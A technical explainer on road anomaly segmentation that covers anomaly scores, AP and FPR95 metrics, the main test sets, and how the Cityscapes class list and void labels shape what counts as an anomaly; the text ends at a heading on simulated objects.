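# Deciding what counts as an anomaly in road-scene segmentation, measured against the Cityscapes classes

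## How road anomaly segmentation is tested and scored

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to one class from a fixed list. In a street photograph, a model labels the road surface "road" and a pedestrian "person". Most models for street scenes learn from Cityscapes, a dataset of densely annotated images from European cities, and predict the 19 classes used in its benchmark. Road anomaly segmentation marks the pixels of objects outside those classes, such as a lost tyre, a cow or a piano.

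A model with a fixed list cannot leave a pixel blank. For each pixel the network computes one number per class, called a logit and written z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A segmentation model's class probabilities for a pixel sum to one whatever the pixel shows, and the model outputs the most probable class. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, call this reliance on a predefined list of classes the closed-set assumption. Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, gave a state-of-the-art segmentation model a street scene with a tiger in it, and the model labelled the tiger "person" with high confidence. No class on the list fits a tiger, but the model still has to divide all the probability among the listed classes. The predicted label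 map can also miss an object entirely. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis, Nakka and colleagues, 2019) shows examples of small items on a road that leave no trace in it.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, tried detecting anomalies with a class for "everything else", using the "background" class of their own training data. This worked less well than looking for pixels where the model's confidence was low. Such a class covers whatever else the training images happened to contain, which may not resemble a new anomaly such as a tiger. The closed list of classes has therefore stayed in use. According to *AD4AD* (2026), most camera-based anomaly detectors still start from a segmentation network with the 19 Cityscapes classes, and Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOSS*, describe the same reliance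 on a closed set of classes in 3D segmentation.

### From class probabilities to an anomaly score

A detector adds a second output to the label map: an anomaly score, one number per pixel, which should be high where no known class fits. The simplest version needs no new training:

score = 1 − (largest class probability)

An asphalt pixel with probability 0.98 for "road" gets an anomaly score of 0.02. If the model gives a tiger pixel a probability of 0.90 for "person", its score is 0.10, almost as low as the asphalt's. This kind of overconfidence is the method's main weakness.

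The opposite error occurs when two known classes look alike, because the network splits the probability between them and gives a familiar object a high anomaly score. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the largest probability with the largest logit, with its sign reversed, since normalisation does not affect it. On their real-image test set, this reduced the share of known pixels falsely flagged at a fixed detection rate from 24.5 to 14.0 percent. Both scores still rise along the borders between classes, but the logit score rises less.

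Later detectors look for other signs of an anomaly. Lis and colleagues used one network to redraw the photograph from the predicted labels and trained a second network to find the differences; a tiger redrawn as a person should stand out. PixOOD compares the features of each image patch with the typical features of every known class and gives a high score when the patch is improbable under all of them. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) adapts this detector for in-car hardware. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) still uses the simple formula to find suspicious regions, which an additional trained branch then refines into object masks.

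### The three-valued answer key

Grading a score map requires a key, an image of the same size in which human annotators have marked the right answer for each pixel. The key has three values, which Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, call anomaly, not anomaly and void. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows the keys of five common test sets with anomalies in red, known classes in black and regions to ignore in white.

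Scoring excludes void pixels, so a detector's output on them counts neither for nor against it. The share of the image excluded varies widely between datasets. Based on the pixel shares Chan and colleagues report, void covers about 4 percent of the image area in their RoadAnomaly21 set, 61 percent in their RoadObstacle21 set and 85 percent in the test part of LostAndFound, an older set of small road hazards.

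### Precision, recall, AP and FPR95

To get a yes-or-no answer, the evaluator picks a threshold and flags every pixel whose score reaches it. Four counts follow. True positives (TP) are flagged anomaly pixels, false positives (FP) are flagged known-class pixels, false negatives (FN) are anomaly pixels below the threshold, and true negatives (TN) are known-class pixels below it. Then:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged pixels that really are anomalous
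- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of anomaly pixels that the detector catches
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of known-class pixels that it wrongly flags

Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually costs precision. Average precision (AP, also AuPRC) condenses the whole trade-off into one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, computes it as a sum over thresholds:

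AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ

Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall at the n-th threshold, so each precision is weighted by the recall gained at that threshold. According to the library's documentation, joining the points with straight lines instead can give too optimistic a figure. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the highest threshold that still gives a recall of at least 95 percent.

Eight pixels from a picture like the tiger's, with invented scores, are enough to show the arithmetic.

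| Pixel | Label in the key | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger, flank | anomaly | 0.90 |
| Street light | void | 0.80 |
| Edge of the kerb | not anomaly | 0.70 |
| Tiger, back | anomaly | 0.60 |
| Patched asphalt | not anomaly | 0.40 |
| Tiger, head (predicted "person") | anomaly | 0.10 |
| Plain asphalt | not anomaly | 0.05 |
| Sky | not anomaly | 0.02 |

Scoring excludes the street light, which leaves three anomaly pixels and four known ones. At a threshold of 0.90, the detector flags only one tiger pixel, so precision is 1 and recall is 1/3. At 0.60, it flags two tiger pixels and the kerb, so precision and recall are both 2/3. At 0.10, it also flags the head and the patched asphalt, so precision is 3/5 and recall is 1. Recall grows by 1/3 at each step, so AP = 1/3 × (1 + 2/3 + 3/5) ≈ 0.76. With three anomaly pixels, 95 percent recall requires flagging all three. Because the detector confidently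 mislabelled the head pixel, the threshold must fall to 0.10, where two of the four known pixels are false alarms and FPR95 is 50 percent.

Blum and colleagues rank detectors by average precision (AP) because known pixels vastly outnumber anomalous ones, which makes measures based on the false positive rate look better than they should. In RoadObstacle21, anomalies cover 0.12 percent of the image area and scored known pixels cover 39.08 percent, so a detector that catches 95 percent of anomaly pixels and wrongly flags 1 percent of known pixels has a precision of about 23 percent. In RoadAnomaly21, the shares are 13.83 and 82.17 percent, and a detector with the same two rates has a precision of 94 percent. Even random scores would have an expected AP of about 14 percent in RoadAnomaly21, compared with 0.3 percent in RoadObstacle21. AP values from different test sets are therefore not comparable.

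Papers also differ in how they average results. Shoeb and colleagues pool the pixels of the whole test set and compute each metric once, so large anomalies count for more and the same threshold applies to every image. To save memory, Hendrycks and colleagues computed the metrics for each image and took the mean. This gives each image equal weight and doesn't penalize a detector whose scores shift from one scene to the next.

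A method can also score well on AP and very badly on FPR95. In the comparison by Shoeb and colleagues on LostAndFound-NoKnown, a filtered version of LostAndFound, LR ranks second of sixteen methods by AP, at 83.70, but has an FPR95 of 100 percent, the worst possible value. LR relies on a general-purpose segmentation model that produces masks only where it is prompted. It probably left more than 5 percent of the anomaly pixels without a mask, so to catch 95 percent of them the threshold had to drop until every pixel was flagged. AP alone would not reveal this failure, so FPR95 is needed to judge a method for a car that must not miss an obstacle.

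Because large objects dominate pixel counts, Chan and colleagues also report a component-level F1, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN count connected patches of pixels. A patch counts as found when its overlap with the prediction exceeds a threshold, and they average the score over thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75. In their first results on RoadAnomaly21, the best method reached an AP of 85.5 but a component F1 of only 34.5.

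### The main test sets

Anomalies are rare, so benchmark makers have to collect or create them. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) groups the datasets by how they did this. For *Lost and Found* (2016), Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues put objects on real roads and filmed them. Lis and colleagues collected photographs from the web for Road Anomaly, and Chan and colleagues extended that collection into RoadAnomaly21. For Fishyscapes Static, Blum and colleagues pasted cut-out objects, such as cats, sofas and aeroplanes, onto Cityscapes images. Hendrycks and colleagues placed 250 object models in a driving simulator for StreetHazards. For BDD-Anomaly, they treated three familiar classes (motorcycle, train and bicycle) as anomalies and removed every image containing them from the training data.

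| Test set | Year | Test images | Anomalies | Scored area | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | 2016 | 1,068 (later papers count 1,203) | real, placed | usually road only | Pinggera and colleagues |
| Road Anomaly | 2019 | 60 | real, from the web | whole image | Lis and colleagues |
| Fishyscapes Static | 2019 | 1,000 | pasted | whole image | Blum and colleagues |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | 2019 | 275 | real, placed | whole image | Blum and colleagues |
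| StreetHazards | 2019 | 1,500 | simulated | whole image | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| BDD-Anomaly | 2019 | 810 | real, held-out classes | whole image | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 2021 | 100 | real, from the web | whole image | Chan and colleagues |
| RoadObstacle21 | 2021 | 327 | real, placed | road only | Chan and colleagues |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 2021 | 1,043 | real, placed | road only | Chan and colleagues |

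Pasting an object into a Cityscapes image takes little effort and makes the object the only new thing in the picture, but a detector may be responding to signs of the pasting. Hendrycks and colleagues point to lighting and orientation that do not match the scene, and Shoeb and colleagues leave Fishyscapes Static out of their comparison partly because many detectors also train on pasted objects. Blum and colleagues foresaw this problem and included the real LostAndFound images as a check. Sets of real images have limits too. *ClimaOoD* (2025) calls the existing sets too limited or too small, and even the newer ComsAmy set has only 468 images. The larger counts in the table also somewhat overstate variety, since the 1,203 LostAndFound frames come from video of 13 scenes, whereas each of the 100 images in RoadAnomaly21 shows a different scene. As *AD4AD* notes, every image in RoadAnomaly21 and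 RoadObstacle21 contains an anomaly, so neither set can be used to measure how often a detector raises an alarm when there is none.

Scores on these sets have risen greatly. On RoadAnomaly21, the simple probability score had an AP of 28.0 in 2021. Mu and colleagues report 96.59 for their detector in 2026, with the next best at 96.33. Changes to the ground-truth labels can easily move a score by more than that gap. Objects in RoadAnomaly21 fill 0.5 to 40 percent of an image, so relabeling a single object at the upper end would affect roughly 3 percent of all anomaly pixels in the set.

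That label depends on the list of known classes and on an annotator's judgement about objects that fit the list badly. In the eight-pixel example, calling the street light "not anomaly" instead of void lowers AP from 0.76 to 0.67, and calling it "anomaly" raises AP to 0.85, even though the detector's scores stay the same. The choice of ignored pixels can matter far more. De Martino and colleagues saw one detector's AP on LostAndFound fall from 87.46 to 0.20 when they removed the ignore labels and scored the full frame. A published AP therefore depends on both the detector and the benchmark's labels, and interpreting it requires knowing how the benchmark maker chose those labels.

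## What the Cityscapes class list includes, leaves out and ignores

Most road anomaly benchmarks take their known classes from Cityscapes, so its class definitions are the first thing to check when a label is disputed. For *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues recorded street scenes from a moving car in 50 cities, mostly in Germany, and avoided heavy rain and snow. Annotators labelled 5,000 images in detail, averaging more than 90 minutes each, and another 20,000 coarsely.

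The Cityscapes annotators labelled 30 classes. Cordts and colleagues chose these based on how often they appear, how relevant they are to applications, how much effort they take to label and how compatible they are with older datasets. They then dropped from the benchmark the classes they considered too rare, which left 19. Of the other 11, eight are ordinary classes such as caravan and bridge, and three are catch-all labels that make up the void category.

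| Group | Labels | Training ID |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation classes (19) | people: person and rider; vehicles: bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train; ground: road, sidewalk and terrain; structures: building, fence and wall; roadside objects: pole, traffic sign and traffic light; also sky and vegetation | 0 to 18 |
| Real classes outside the evaluation (8) | parking, rail track, guard rail, bridge, tunnel, pole group, caravan, trailer | 255 |
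| Void classes (3) | ground, dynamic, static | 255 |
| Technical labels, not among the 30 | ego vehicle, unlabeled, out of roi, rectification border | 255 |

The training IDs come from Cityscapes' *labels.py*, a file in the dataset's software tools that maps the annotators' labels to the numbers used in training. The technical labels mark the visible part of the recording car, unlabelled pixels, a five-pixel strip around the image, and border areas distorted by aligning the two stereo cameras. Licence plates also have a label, but it has no number of its own, and their pixels count as part of the vehicle.

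After the conversion, a caravan, a dog, a mountain and the recording car's own bodywork all carry the number 255. The original annotations still separate the caravan from the dog, but not the dog from a suitcase, because dogs and suitcases are both labelled "dynamic". Ignoring 255 is only a default, and users can adapt the numbering, according to the comments in the file. A user reported on GitHub that an official script for preparing instance labels could wrongly turn caravans and trailers into training classes in some images, so the converted files are worth checking for anyone who relies on caravans being ignored.

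The 19 evaluation classes were chosen before the full label list was final. In a 2015 workshop paper, *The Cityscapes Dataset*, Cordts and colleagues planned 25 labels and listed the same 19 for evaluation, with "tree" in place of "vegetation". Parking, rail track, guard rail, pole group, caravan and trailer were added later. A known class can also keep its name while its contents change. In 2015, "road" meant the surface where cars drive or stand, which seems to include car parks, but in the final list a parking area with its own surface or level is a separate class that training ignores.

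Rarity is also only a partial explanation for excluding classes from the evaluation. Dataset Ninja's *Cityscapes Dataset*, a page of statistics computed from the annotation files, lists the classes in what appears to be descending order of the number of images that contain them. Parking, which is excluded, comes before motorcycle, truck and bus, and bridge, also excluded, comes before train. Counting pixels might give a different order. Either way, it would be a mistake to assume that the eight excluded classes hardly appear in a network's training images.

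### Where the written definitions draw the lines

In the paper's supplement, Cordts and colleagues define each class in a few lines. These definitions guided both labelling and quality control. The table shows how they apply to objects likely to cause problems in an anomaly test set.

| Object | Cityscapes label | One of the 19? |
|---|---|---|
| Jeep, SUV, van with cab and load space in one body | car | yes |
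| Pickup, van with a separate load body, a truck's own trailer | truck | yes |
| Trailer behind a car | trailer | no |
| Caravan, motor home | caravan | no |
| Person on foot, seated or pushing a bicycle | person | yes |
| Person on a horse, Segway or skateboard, in a wheelchair or in a convertible | rider | yes |
| Bus stop, scaffolding on a building | building | yes |
| Front of an official sign | traffic sign | yes |
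| Movable trash bin, pushchair, luggage, animal, chair, table | dynamic | no |
| Mountain, street light, back of a traffic sign, permanently mounted commercial sign | static | no |
| Area that cars and pedestrians share all day | ground | no |

Chan and colleagues give cars, vans and rickshaws as an example of a fuzzy class boundary. In the Cityscapes definitions, a one-piece van is a car and a van with a separate body is a truck, so a labeller who confuses the two still picks a known class and doesn't make the van an anomaly. Rickshaws appear in none of the definitions. A labeller has to either stretch a vehicle class to include them, which makes them known objects, or fall back on "dynamic", which leaves them outside the known classes.

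A trailer counts as a known object if a truck is towing it, but is ignored if a car is.

Cityscapes distinguishes persons from riders by how they would move. Someone who would walk is a person, even if they are sitting down, and someone who would use a device is a rider. The "rider" label covers only the human. Bicycles and motorcycles have their own classes, but wheelchairs and skateboards do not, so by the wording of the definitions they belong under "dynamic".

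Cityscapes labels the driver of a closed car "car" rather than "person" or "rider", because the driver is visible only through a window and Cityscapes treats holes in an object as part of that object. Its website gives two examples: everything visible through a car window is "car", and everything behind a tree's leaves is "tree". By the same rule, a dog on the back seat is "car" and a sofa behind a fence is "fence". This kept the outlines simple to draw, but some pixels with a known label show something else.

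"Static" covers both areas that annotators could not identify because of distance or occlusion and identifiable fixed objects that have no class of their own, such as mountains. It can also cover part of an object. A lamp post is "pole" up to the lamp, and the lamp itself is "static" if it is wider than the pole, as most are. *OoDIS* (2024), a benchmark for separating individual anomalous objects, describes ignored regions as ambiguous ones for which no class can be defined, and lists bridges, advertisement posts, the backs of street signs and dark regions as common cases in Cityscapes. That description fits the dark regions but not bridges, which have a clearly defined Cityscapes class and are only left out of the evaluation.

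Objects labelled "static" are in nearly every training image. Dataset Ninja counts 47,221 "static" outlines in 3,445 of the 3,475 images with public detailed annotations, and finds "road" in slightly fewer (3,419). The "static" outlines take up about 2 percent of the area of the images that contain them. The visible share is probably smaller, because annotators drew distant objects first and nearer ones over them, and the 2 percent figure appears to include the covered parts.

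"Ground" is a fallback for horizontal surfaces that are hard to classify. It includes shared zones and flat roundabouts with a kerb around them, which can look much like a road or pavement. Ackermann and Sakaridis (2023), in *Maskomaly*, built an anomaly detector on an ordinary Cityscapes network and found that the ambiguous labelling of ground had influenced some of the network's outputs. They had to add those outputs to the known classes by hand, choosing them by their overlap with predicted street areas.

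### How consistently annotators applied the list

Cordts and colleagues told their annotators to give unclear regions a void label, so that training and evaluation would ignore them. Void therefore covers both objects without a class and regions the annotators were unsure about, and the finished label map does not distinguish between them.

To measure consistency, Cordts and colleagues had 30 images labeled twice, by different annotators under the same quality control. The two versions agreed on 96 percent of all pixels. Agreement rose to 98 percent when pixels that at least one annotator had labeled void were excluded.

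For anomaly labels, the gap between these two figures matters more than the high agreement, because the important border is the one between void and the other classes, and Cityscapes annotators were much less consistent there than the 98 percent suggests. They disagreed on 4 percent of all pixels. Void covers only a small part of the images, so the 2 percent disagreement on the remaining pixels accounts for almost 2 of those 4 points. Roughly half of all disagreement therefore involved a void label, though this estimate is coarse because the published figures are rounded.

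The agreement figure also counts pixels rather than objects. Roads, buildings and vegetation fill most of a street image and are easy to recognise, so two annotators could disagree about every caravan in the 30 images and still agree on nearly all pixels. Agreement shows only that both annotators read the definitions in the same way, not whether the definitions are suitable for judging anomalies, which was not their purpose.

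### What training does with an ignored pixel

A segmentation network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. In the usual form, the loss adds up one term per labelled pixel:

loss = − Σ log pᵢ(yᵢ), over all pixels i with one of the 19 classes

Here yᵢ is the pixel's label and pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability the network gives that label. Training changes the network's weights according to the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each weight. For a labelled pixel, the gradient with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − 1 if k is the correct class and pₖ otherwise. A road pixel with a probability of 0.98 for "road" therefore pushes the "road" logit up by 0.02 and the other logits down by a total of 0.02.

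The loss sum excludes ignored pixels. Cordts and colleagues excluded void pixels in their own training runs so that these pixels would produce no gradient. The loss is therefore the same whether the network assigns a trash bin a 0.99 probability of being "building" or spreads its probability evenly over all 19 classes. Training gives the network no signal to treat the bin as unknown or to be confident about it.

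But the bin remains in the picture. A convolutional layer, the basic part of many vision networks, computes its output at each position from a small window of pixels:

hᵢ = Σ w_d · xᵢ₊d, over all offsets d within the window

The xᵢ₊d are the pixel values around position i, and the w_d are weights that the network learns. Suppose i is a pavement pixel just beside the bin. It has a label, so it contributes to the loss, and the gradient for the weight w_d contains the product gᵢ · xᵢ₊d, where gᵢ is the gradient at hᵢ. If the offset d reaches into the bin, xᵢ₊d is a bin pixel, so the bin's colours and edges help to set the weights even though the bin has no label.

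In a network with many layers, each prediction depends on an area much larger than the pixel being classified, called the receptive field. When Cordts and colleagues cut images in half for training, they made the halves overlap by enough to cover this area. Because the receptive field takes in nearby objects, the network learns to recognise pavement next to bins, road under dogs and buildings behind street lights. It is hard to predict how much this affects the anomaly score on the bin itself, because the loss doesn't constrain the output there.

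Coarse annotations cover only 67.5 percent of pixels, compared with 97.1 percent for the detailed ones. Cordts and colleagues ignored void pixels in both, so more pixels are ignored with the coarse annotations. Two models with the same 19 classes may therefore have been trained on images with very different amounts of unlabelled scenery.

Newer networks that predict masks can learn from ignored pixels. *Per-Pixel Classification is Not All You Need for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) introduced a network of this kind, which divides the image into regions and gives each region probabilities for the known classes plus a "no object" label, making 20 options for Cityscapes instead of 19. The loss has one part for a region's class and one for the shape of its mask. A bin's pixels belong to none of the known masks, so unless the training code also removes ignored pixels from the shape part, the network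 learns, for example, that the bin lies outside the building behind it.

Ackermann and Sakaridis found that some of the masks predicted by a segmentation network trained only on Cityscapes pick up anomalies. They combined these masks with a search for areas that no known class covered, and reached an AP of 93.4 on RoadAnomaly21, against 86.1 for the next-best method that also used no outlier training data. The "no object" label did not reliably separate coherent objects from noise, so they chose the useful masks by their overlap with real anomalies in a small validation set. On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, over half of the anomaly pixels fell inside masks of known classes. The useful masks may result from the unlabelled objects in Cityscapes, but Ackermann and Sakaridis did not test this by training a network without those objects.

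### "Not a known class" and "never seen in training"

People often use these two descriptions of an anomaly interchangeably. With Cityscapes, they pick out different objects.

| | In the training images | Not in the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Fits one of the 19 classes | ordinary car | car in a colour that is new to the network |
| Fits none of the 19 classes | caravan, trash bin | tiger, piano (presumably) |

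The descriptions lead to the same verdict on the ordinary car and the tiger, but to different verdicts on the caravan and the bin, which fit no known class but appear in the training images. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that void regions are not strictly anomalies, since they were present during training. They also do not count an object from a known class as an anomaly when only its colour is new.

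Removing images can make the two sets coincide. *Segmenting Known Objects and Unseen Unknowns without Prior Knowledge* (2022) describes an experiment that holds back some object classes and deletes every training image that contains them. Earlier work had relabelled such objects as void and kept the images. Deleting images this way from Cityscapes would leave almost none, because nearly every image contains "static" regions.

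The first description is also far easier to check. A labeller can read 19 definitions in a few minutes. To find out whether Cityscapes contains a goat, someone would have to look through all the "dynamic" outlines, because the label does not record the kind of object. Even a complete search would not cover the images used in earlier training. All the baseline networks that Cordts and colleagues tested were first trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them animals. That training included telling dog breeds apart, although Cityscapes has no class for dogs.

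*Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2020) reports that training a network on the ignored objects helped it find other unlabelled Cityscapes objects but not the hazards in LostAndFound.

### Four objects under the definitions

A pickup is a known object because the Cityscapes definition of "truck" names pickups. It would still be known if a labeller called it a car. Any trailer it pulls is also "truck", because the definition includes trucks' trailers. The definition does not mention loads, so the labeller has to judge how to label a sofa on the open bed.

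The definition of "car" excludes trailers, and "caravan" takes priority over "trailer" for anything people live in. A caravan therefore has a precise label, but its training ID is 255, which means it is ignored. A camper van is harder to classify because its one-piece body makes it a car, its signs of living quarters make it a caravan, and the definitions give "caravan" priority only over "trailer". It is a known object if labelled "car" but is ignored if labelled "caravan".

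Cityscapes puts a ridden horse and its rider in different classes. The human is a "rider", since the definition lists horses among the means of transport. The horse is an animal and therefore "dynamic", a class that is ignored, whereas a motorcyclist and the motorcycle both belong to known classes. Benchmarks disagree about animals, so the horse may count as an anomaly or as void. If it counts as an anomaly and a detector flags horse and rider as one object, the rider's pixels are false positives.

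Cityscapes puts movable trash bins in the "dynamic" class and bins bolted to the pavement in "static", and training ignores both classes. Both kinds of bin are anomalies if an anomaly is anything outside the class list, but probably not if it has to be something the network hasn't seen. Some test sets don't require a decision. For example, *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification* shows a LostAndFound scene in which the detector flags a garbage bin in the background, but the evaluation ignores the detection because it lies outside the scored area.

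## Choosing a rule for what is an anomaly

"Outside the class list" and "not seen in training" are two of at least five rules in use for deciding what an anomaly is. Under each rule, an object is an anomaly if:

- it fits none of the classes that the network learned to predict (the class-definition rule)
- nothing of its kind appears anywhere in the training images (the never-seen rule)
- the benchmark maker deliberately took its class out of the training data (the held-out rule)
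- it stands or lies on the road, whatever it is (the obstacle rule)
- it is a rare or strange example of a known class (the odd-instance rule)

A sofa in a traffic lane is an anomaly under most of these rules, but the rules differ on bicycles, trash bins and tractors, which are far more common on real roads.

### Fitting no class, or never having been seen

The class-definition rule is the usual one for road scenes. Chan and colleagues define anomalies as objects that fit none of the class definitions in the training data. For RoadAnomaly21, they take those definitions from the 19 Cityscapes evaluation classes.

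A good argument for this rule is that the network always mislabels an object whose class isn't on its list, even if the training images included thousands like it. A detector that finds all such objects therefore finds the places where the label map must be wrong.

Chan and colleagues also give a stricter rule in the same paper, counting as anomalous any object that "strictly cannot be seen in the Cityscapes data". Elsewhere they describe the task as finding object classes that a network has never seen in training and therefore cannot segment correctly. That inference is sound, but the converse is not, because the network has seen caravans and still has no correct label for them.

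The never-seen rule makes sense if the aim is to measure how a detector handles objects that are truly new to it. Some detectors learn from the ignored parts of Cityscapes. Blum and colleagues trained two of their baselines to treat void pixels as unknown. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (Sodano, Magistri and colleagues, 2024) also uses unlabelled areas as stand-ins for unknown objects during training. A trash bin is close to a training example for such a detector, so finding one in a test image is little evidence of how the detector would handle a camel.

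The rule that an anomaly must be absent from Cityscapes is hard to check, and a reasonable guess can be wrong. For Fishyscapes Static, Blum and colleagues pasted in twelve kinds of object that "cannot be found in Cityscapes": aeroplanes, birds, boats, bottles, cats, chairs, cows, dogs, horses, sheep, sofas and television monitors. But the Cityscapes definition of "dynamic" names chairs as an example, so the annotators had presumably come across some. It also names animals. The twelve kinds still satisfy the class-definition rule, because none of them belongs to an evaluation class.

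Which objects count as "seen" also depends on the detector's training data. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise LostAndFound because, by their count, methods are allowed to train on many of its 35 different anomalous objects, and only nine are new at test time. For a detector that never trained on LostAndFound images, all 35 would be new. A fixed set of labels therefore cannot follow the never-seen rule both for detectors that trained on those images and for detectors that did not.

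In RoadAnomaly21, the labels mostly follow the class-definition rule. The labelling policy of Chan and colleagues has three parts:

1. Whatever fits a Cityscapes class definition is "not anomaly".
2. Whatever cannot be clearly assigned to a class is "anomaly".
3. Objects of little interest in a street scene, such as distant mountains, water and street lights, are "void", and so are ambiguous cases.

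At least three people reviewed each labelled image, but the policy does not include searching the training images. As one result, boat trailers count as anomalies. Bogdoll and colleagues list them among the unknown vehicles in RoadAnomaly21. The Cityscapes training images do contain trailers, though perhaps none carrying a boat.

The policy also leaves room for disagreement. An object that an annotator cannot clearly assign to a Cityscapes class should be "anomaly" under the second part, but it might equally count as ambiguous, which would make it "void" under the third. Chan and colleagues give a strong visual difference from Cityscapes as one source of ambiguity. This narrows the overlap between the two rules but does not remove it.

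### Two problems with the strict rule, and the obstacle task

Chan and colleagues say themselves that their strict definition is sometimes ill-defined, and they give two reasons.

One is the void regions, which are anomalies under the class-definition rule but not under the never-seen rule.

The borders between some classes are also unclear, such as those between cars, vans and rickshaws. Suppose a detector gives a rickshaw a medium anomaly score. If the rickshaw is labelled an anomaly, the score is too low and lowers recall, but if it is labelled a car, the same score may be high enough to add false positives. Either label is defensible, and the detector's result depends on which one the annotator chose.

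To avoid having to decide whether an object is in the training images or fits a Cityscapes class, Chan and colleagues added a second task, RoadObstacle21. They labelled the drivable area "not obstacle", including patches of road that look different from the rest, and every object enclosed by it "obstacle". A bin in the road is an obstacle no matter how many bins the training images contain, and a rickshaw is an obstacle whether or not it counts as a car. The task also has a practical purpose, because an automated car needs to know that the road ahead is clear of any hazard, familiar or not.

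The obstacle rule amounts to the class-definition rule with a list of one class. Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*, describe it this way in their comparison of test sets, where RoadObstacle21 has one known class and the other road sets have 19. An ordinary segmentation network can supply a simple score for this task:

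obstacle score = 1 − p(road)

If the tiger pixel that the network labels "person" has a probability of 0.01 for "road", its obstacle score is 0.99, compared with only 0.10 for the usual anomaly score. The wrong label doesn't matter here because neither a tiger nor a person belongs on the road surface. The obstacle score fails when the network classifies the object as road, which happens with small items.

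Recognising the road becomes difficult instead. Chan and colleagues tested learned embedding density, a detector that estimates how probable a pixel's features are given the training images. It ranked fourth of ten methods by AP on RoadAnomaly21 and last of eleven on RoadObstacle21. They attribute the poor results of such methods to road surfaces that differ from those in Cityscapes. Even a detector designed for obstacles, which fills in patches of road and compares the result with the photograph, had an AP of 93.5 on grey asphalt but only 21.0 on a cracked road surrounded by snow.

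RoadObstacle21 also tests less than the obstacle rule covers. Chan and colleagues chose only obstacles that count as anomalies, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. When they adapted LostAndFound for the same task, they removed images whose obstacles were people or bicycles, because the detectors they were testing detect unfamiliar objects. This was fair to the detectors, but a high score on either set does not show that a detector would flag a familiar object on the road, such as a person lying in a lane. To flag familiar objects too, a car would have to combine the anomaly score with the ordinary label map.

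Sodano and colleagues offer another way to deal with fuzzy borders. Their network marks an object as unknown and also names the known class it most resembles. During training it stores, for each class k, the average feature vector μ_k of correctly labelled pixels and their spread Σ_k. A new pixel with features f then gets a score for its fit to each class:

s_k(f) = exp(−½ (f − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (f − μ_k))

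If even the best fit is poor, the pixel is probably unknown, but the scores still show which known class is nearest. An output such as "unknown, similar to a car" would suit a rickshaw, and Sodano and colleagues suggest that a planning system could use it to estimate how the object will move. The benchmarks described here score only whether each pixel is an anomaly, so this extra information does not raise AP.

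### Classes held out of training

Hendrycks and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown training content by controlling the training data. They built BDD-Anomaly from BDD100K, a large set of driving images that already had labels for 18 classes. They moved every image with a motorcycle, train or bicycle to the test set, which left 6,280 training images and 910 validation images.

This has the advantage of using real photographs and existing pixel labels. If those labels are right, the street images used to train the network contain no motorcycles, so the class-definition rule and the never-seen rule both count a motorcycle as an anomaly.

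But the guarantee applies only to networks trained on that split. A network trained on Cityscapes has learned "bicycle" as a class and may assign it a probability of 0.95 at a bicycle pixel. The pixel's anomaly score is then 0.05, which is correct for Cityscapes but counts as a miss in BDD-Anomaly, so a network that recognises bicycles better scores worse there. Chan and colleagues left BDD-Anomaly out of their experiments because its anomalies are "not strictly unknown" to most segmentation models, and because they found known objects mislabelled as trains or bicycles. They cite Hendrycks and colleagues as using the same definition of an anomaly as their own. The definition is the same, but the class lists differ, so a bicycle is an anomaly under one list and not the other.

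Held-out classes may also look much like the classes that remain. *Dense outlier detection and open-set recognition* (2021) makes this objection to BDD-Anomaly, where trains resemble buses and motorcycles resemble bicycles. It also objects to a test in which the detector is trained on Cityscapes and rickshaws in Indian street images are the anomalies, since rickshaws resemble both motorcycles and cars. A low score on a train might mean that the detector is bad at detecting unfamiliar objects, or only that the train looks like a bus.

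That criticism concerns an earlier version of BDD-Anomaly in which bicycles were still a known class. The later version also treats bicycles as anomalies, which removes the motorcycle–bicycle problem but not the train–bus one. *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP* (2020) reports 361 test images for the earlier version, compared with 810 in the later one. Anyone comparing BDD-Anomaly scores from different papers should check which version each paper used.

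The Real NVP paper holds out different classes. Its Vistas-NP set, based on the street images of Mapillary Vistas, excludes people and all three kinds of rider from training, so no class that looks like a human remains there. This solves the resemblance problem, but people appear in so many street photographs that 11,167 of the 20,000 images had to go into the test set. Treating an ordinary pedestrian as an anomaly makes sense in a controlled experiment but would be an odd definition for anyone designing a car.

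Removing whole images also makes whatever usually appears beside a held-out object rarer in training. In BDD-Anomaly, cyclists keep a known label, but removing the images with bicycles also removes most pictures of cyclists from the training set. A detector might then give cyclists high anomaly scores, which would count as false positives. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report results for individual known classes, so the size of this effect is unclear.

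### Objects inserted into a simulation

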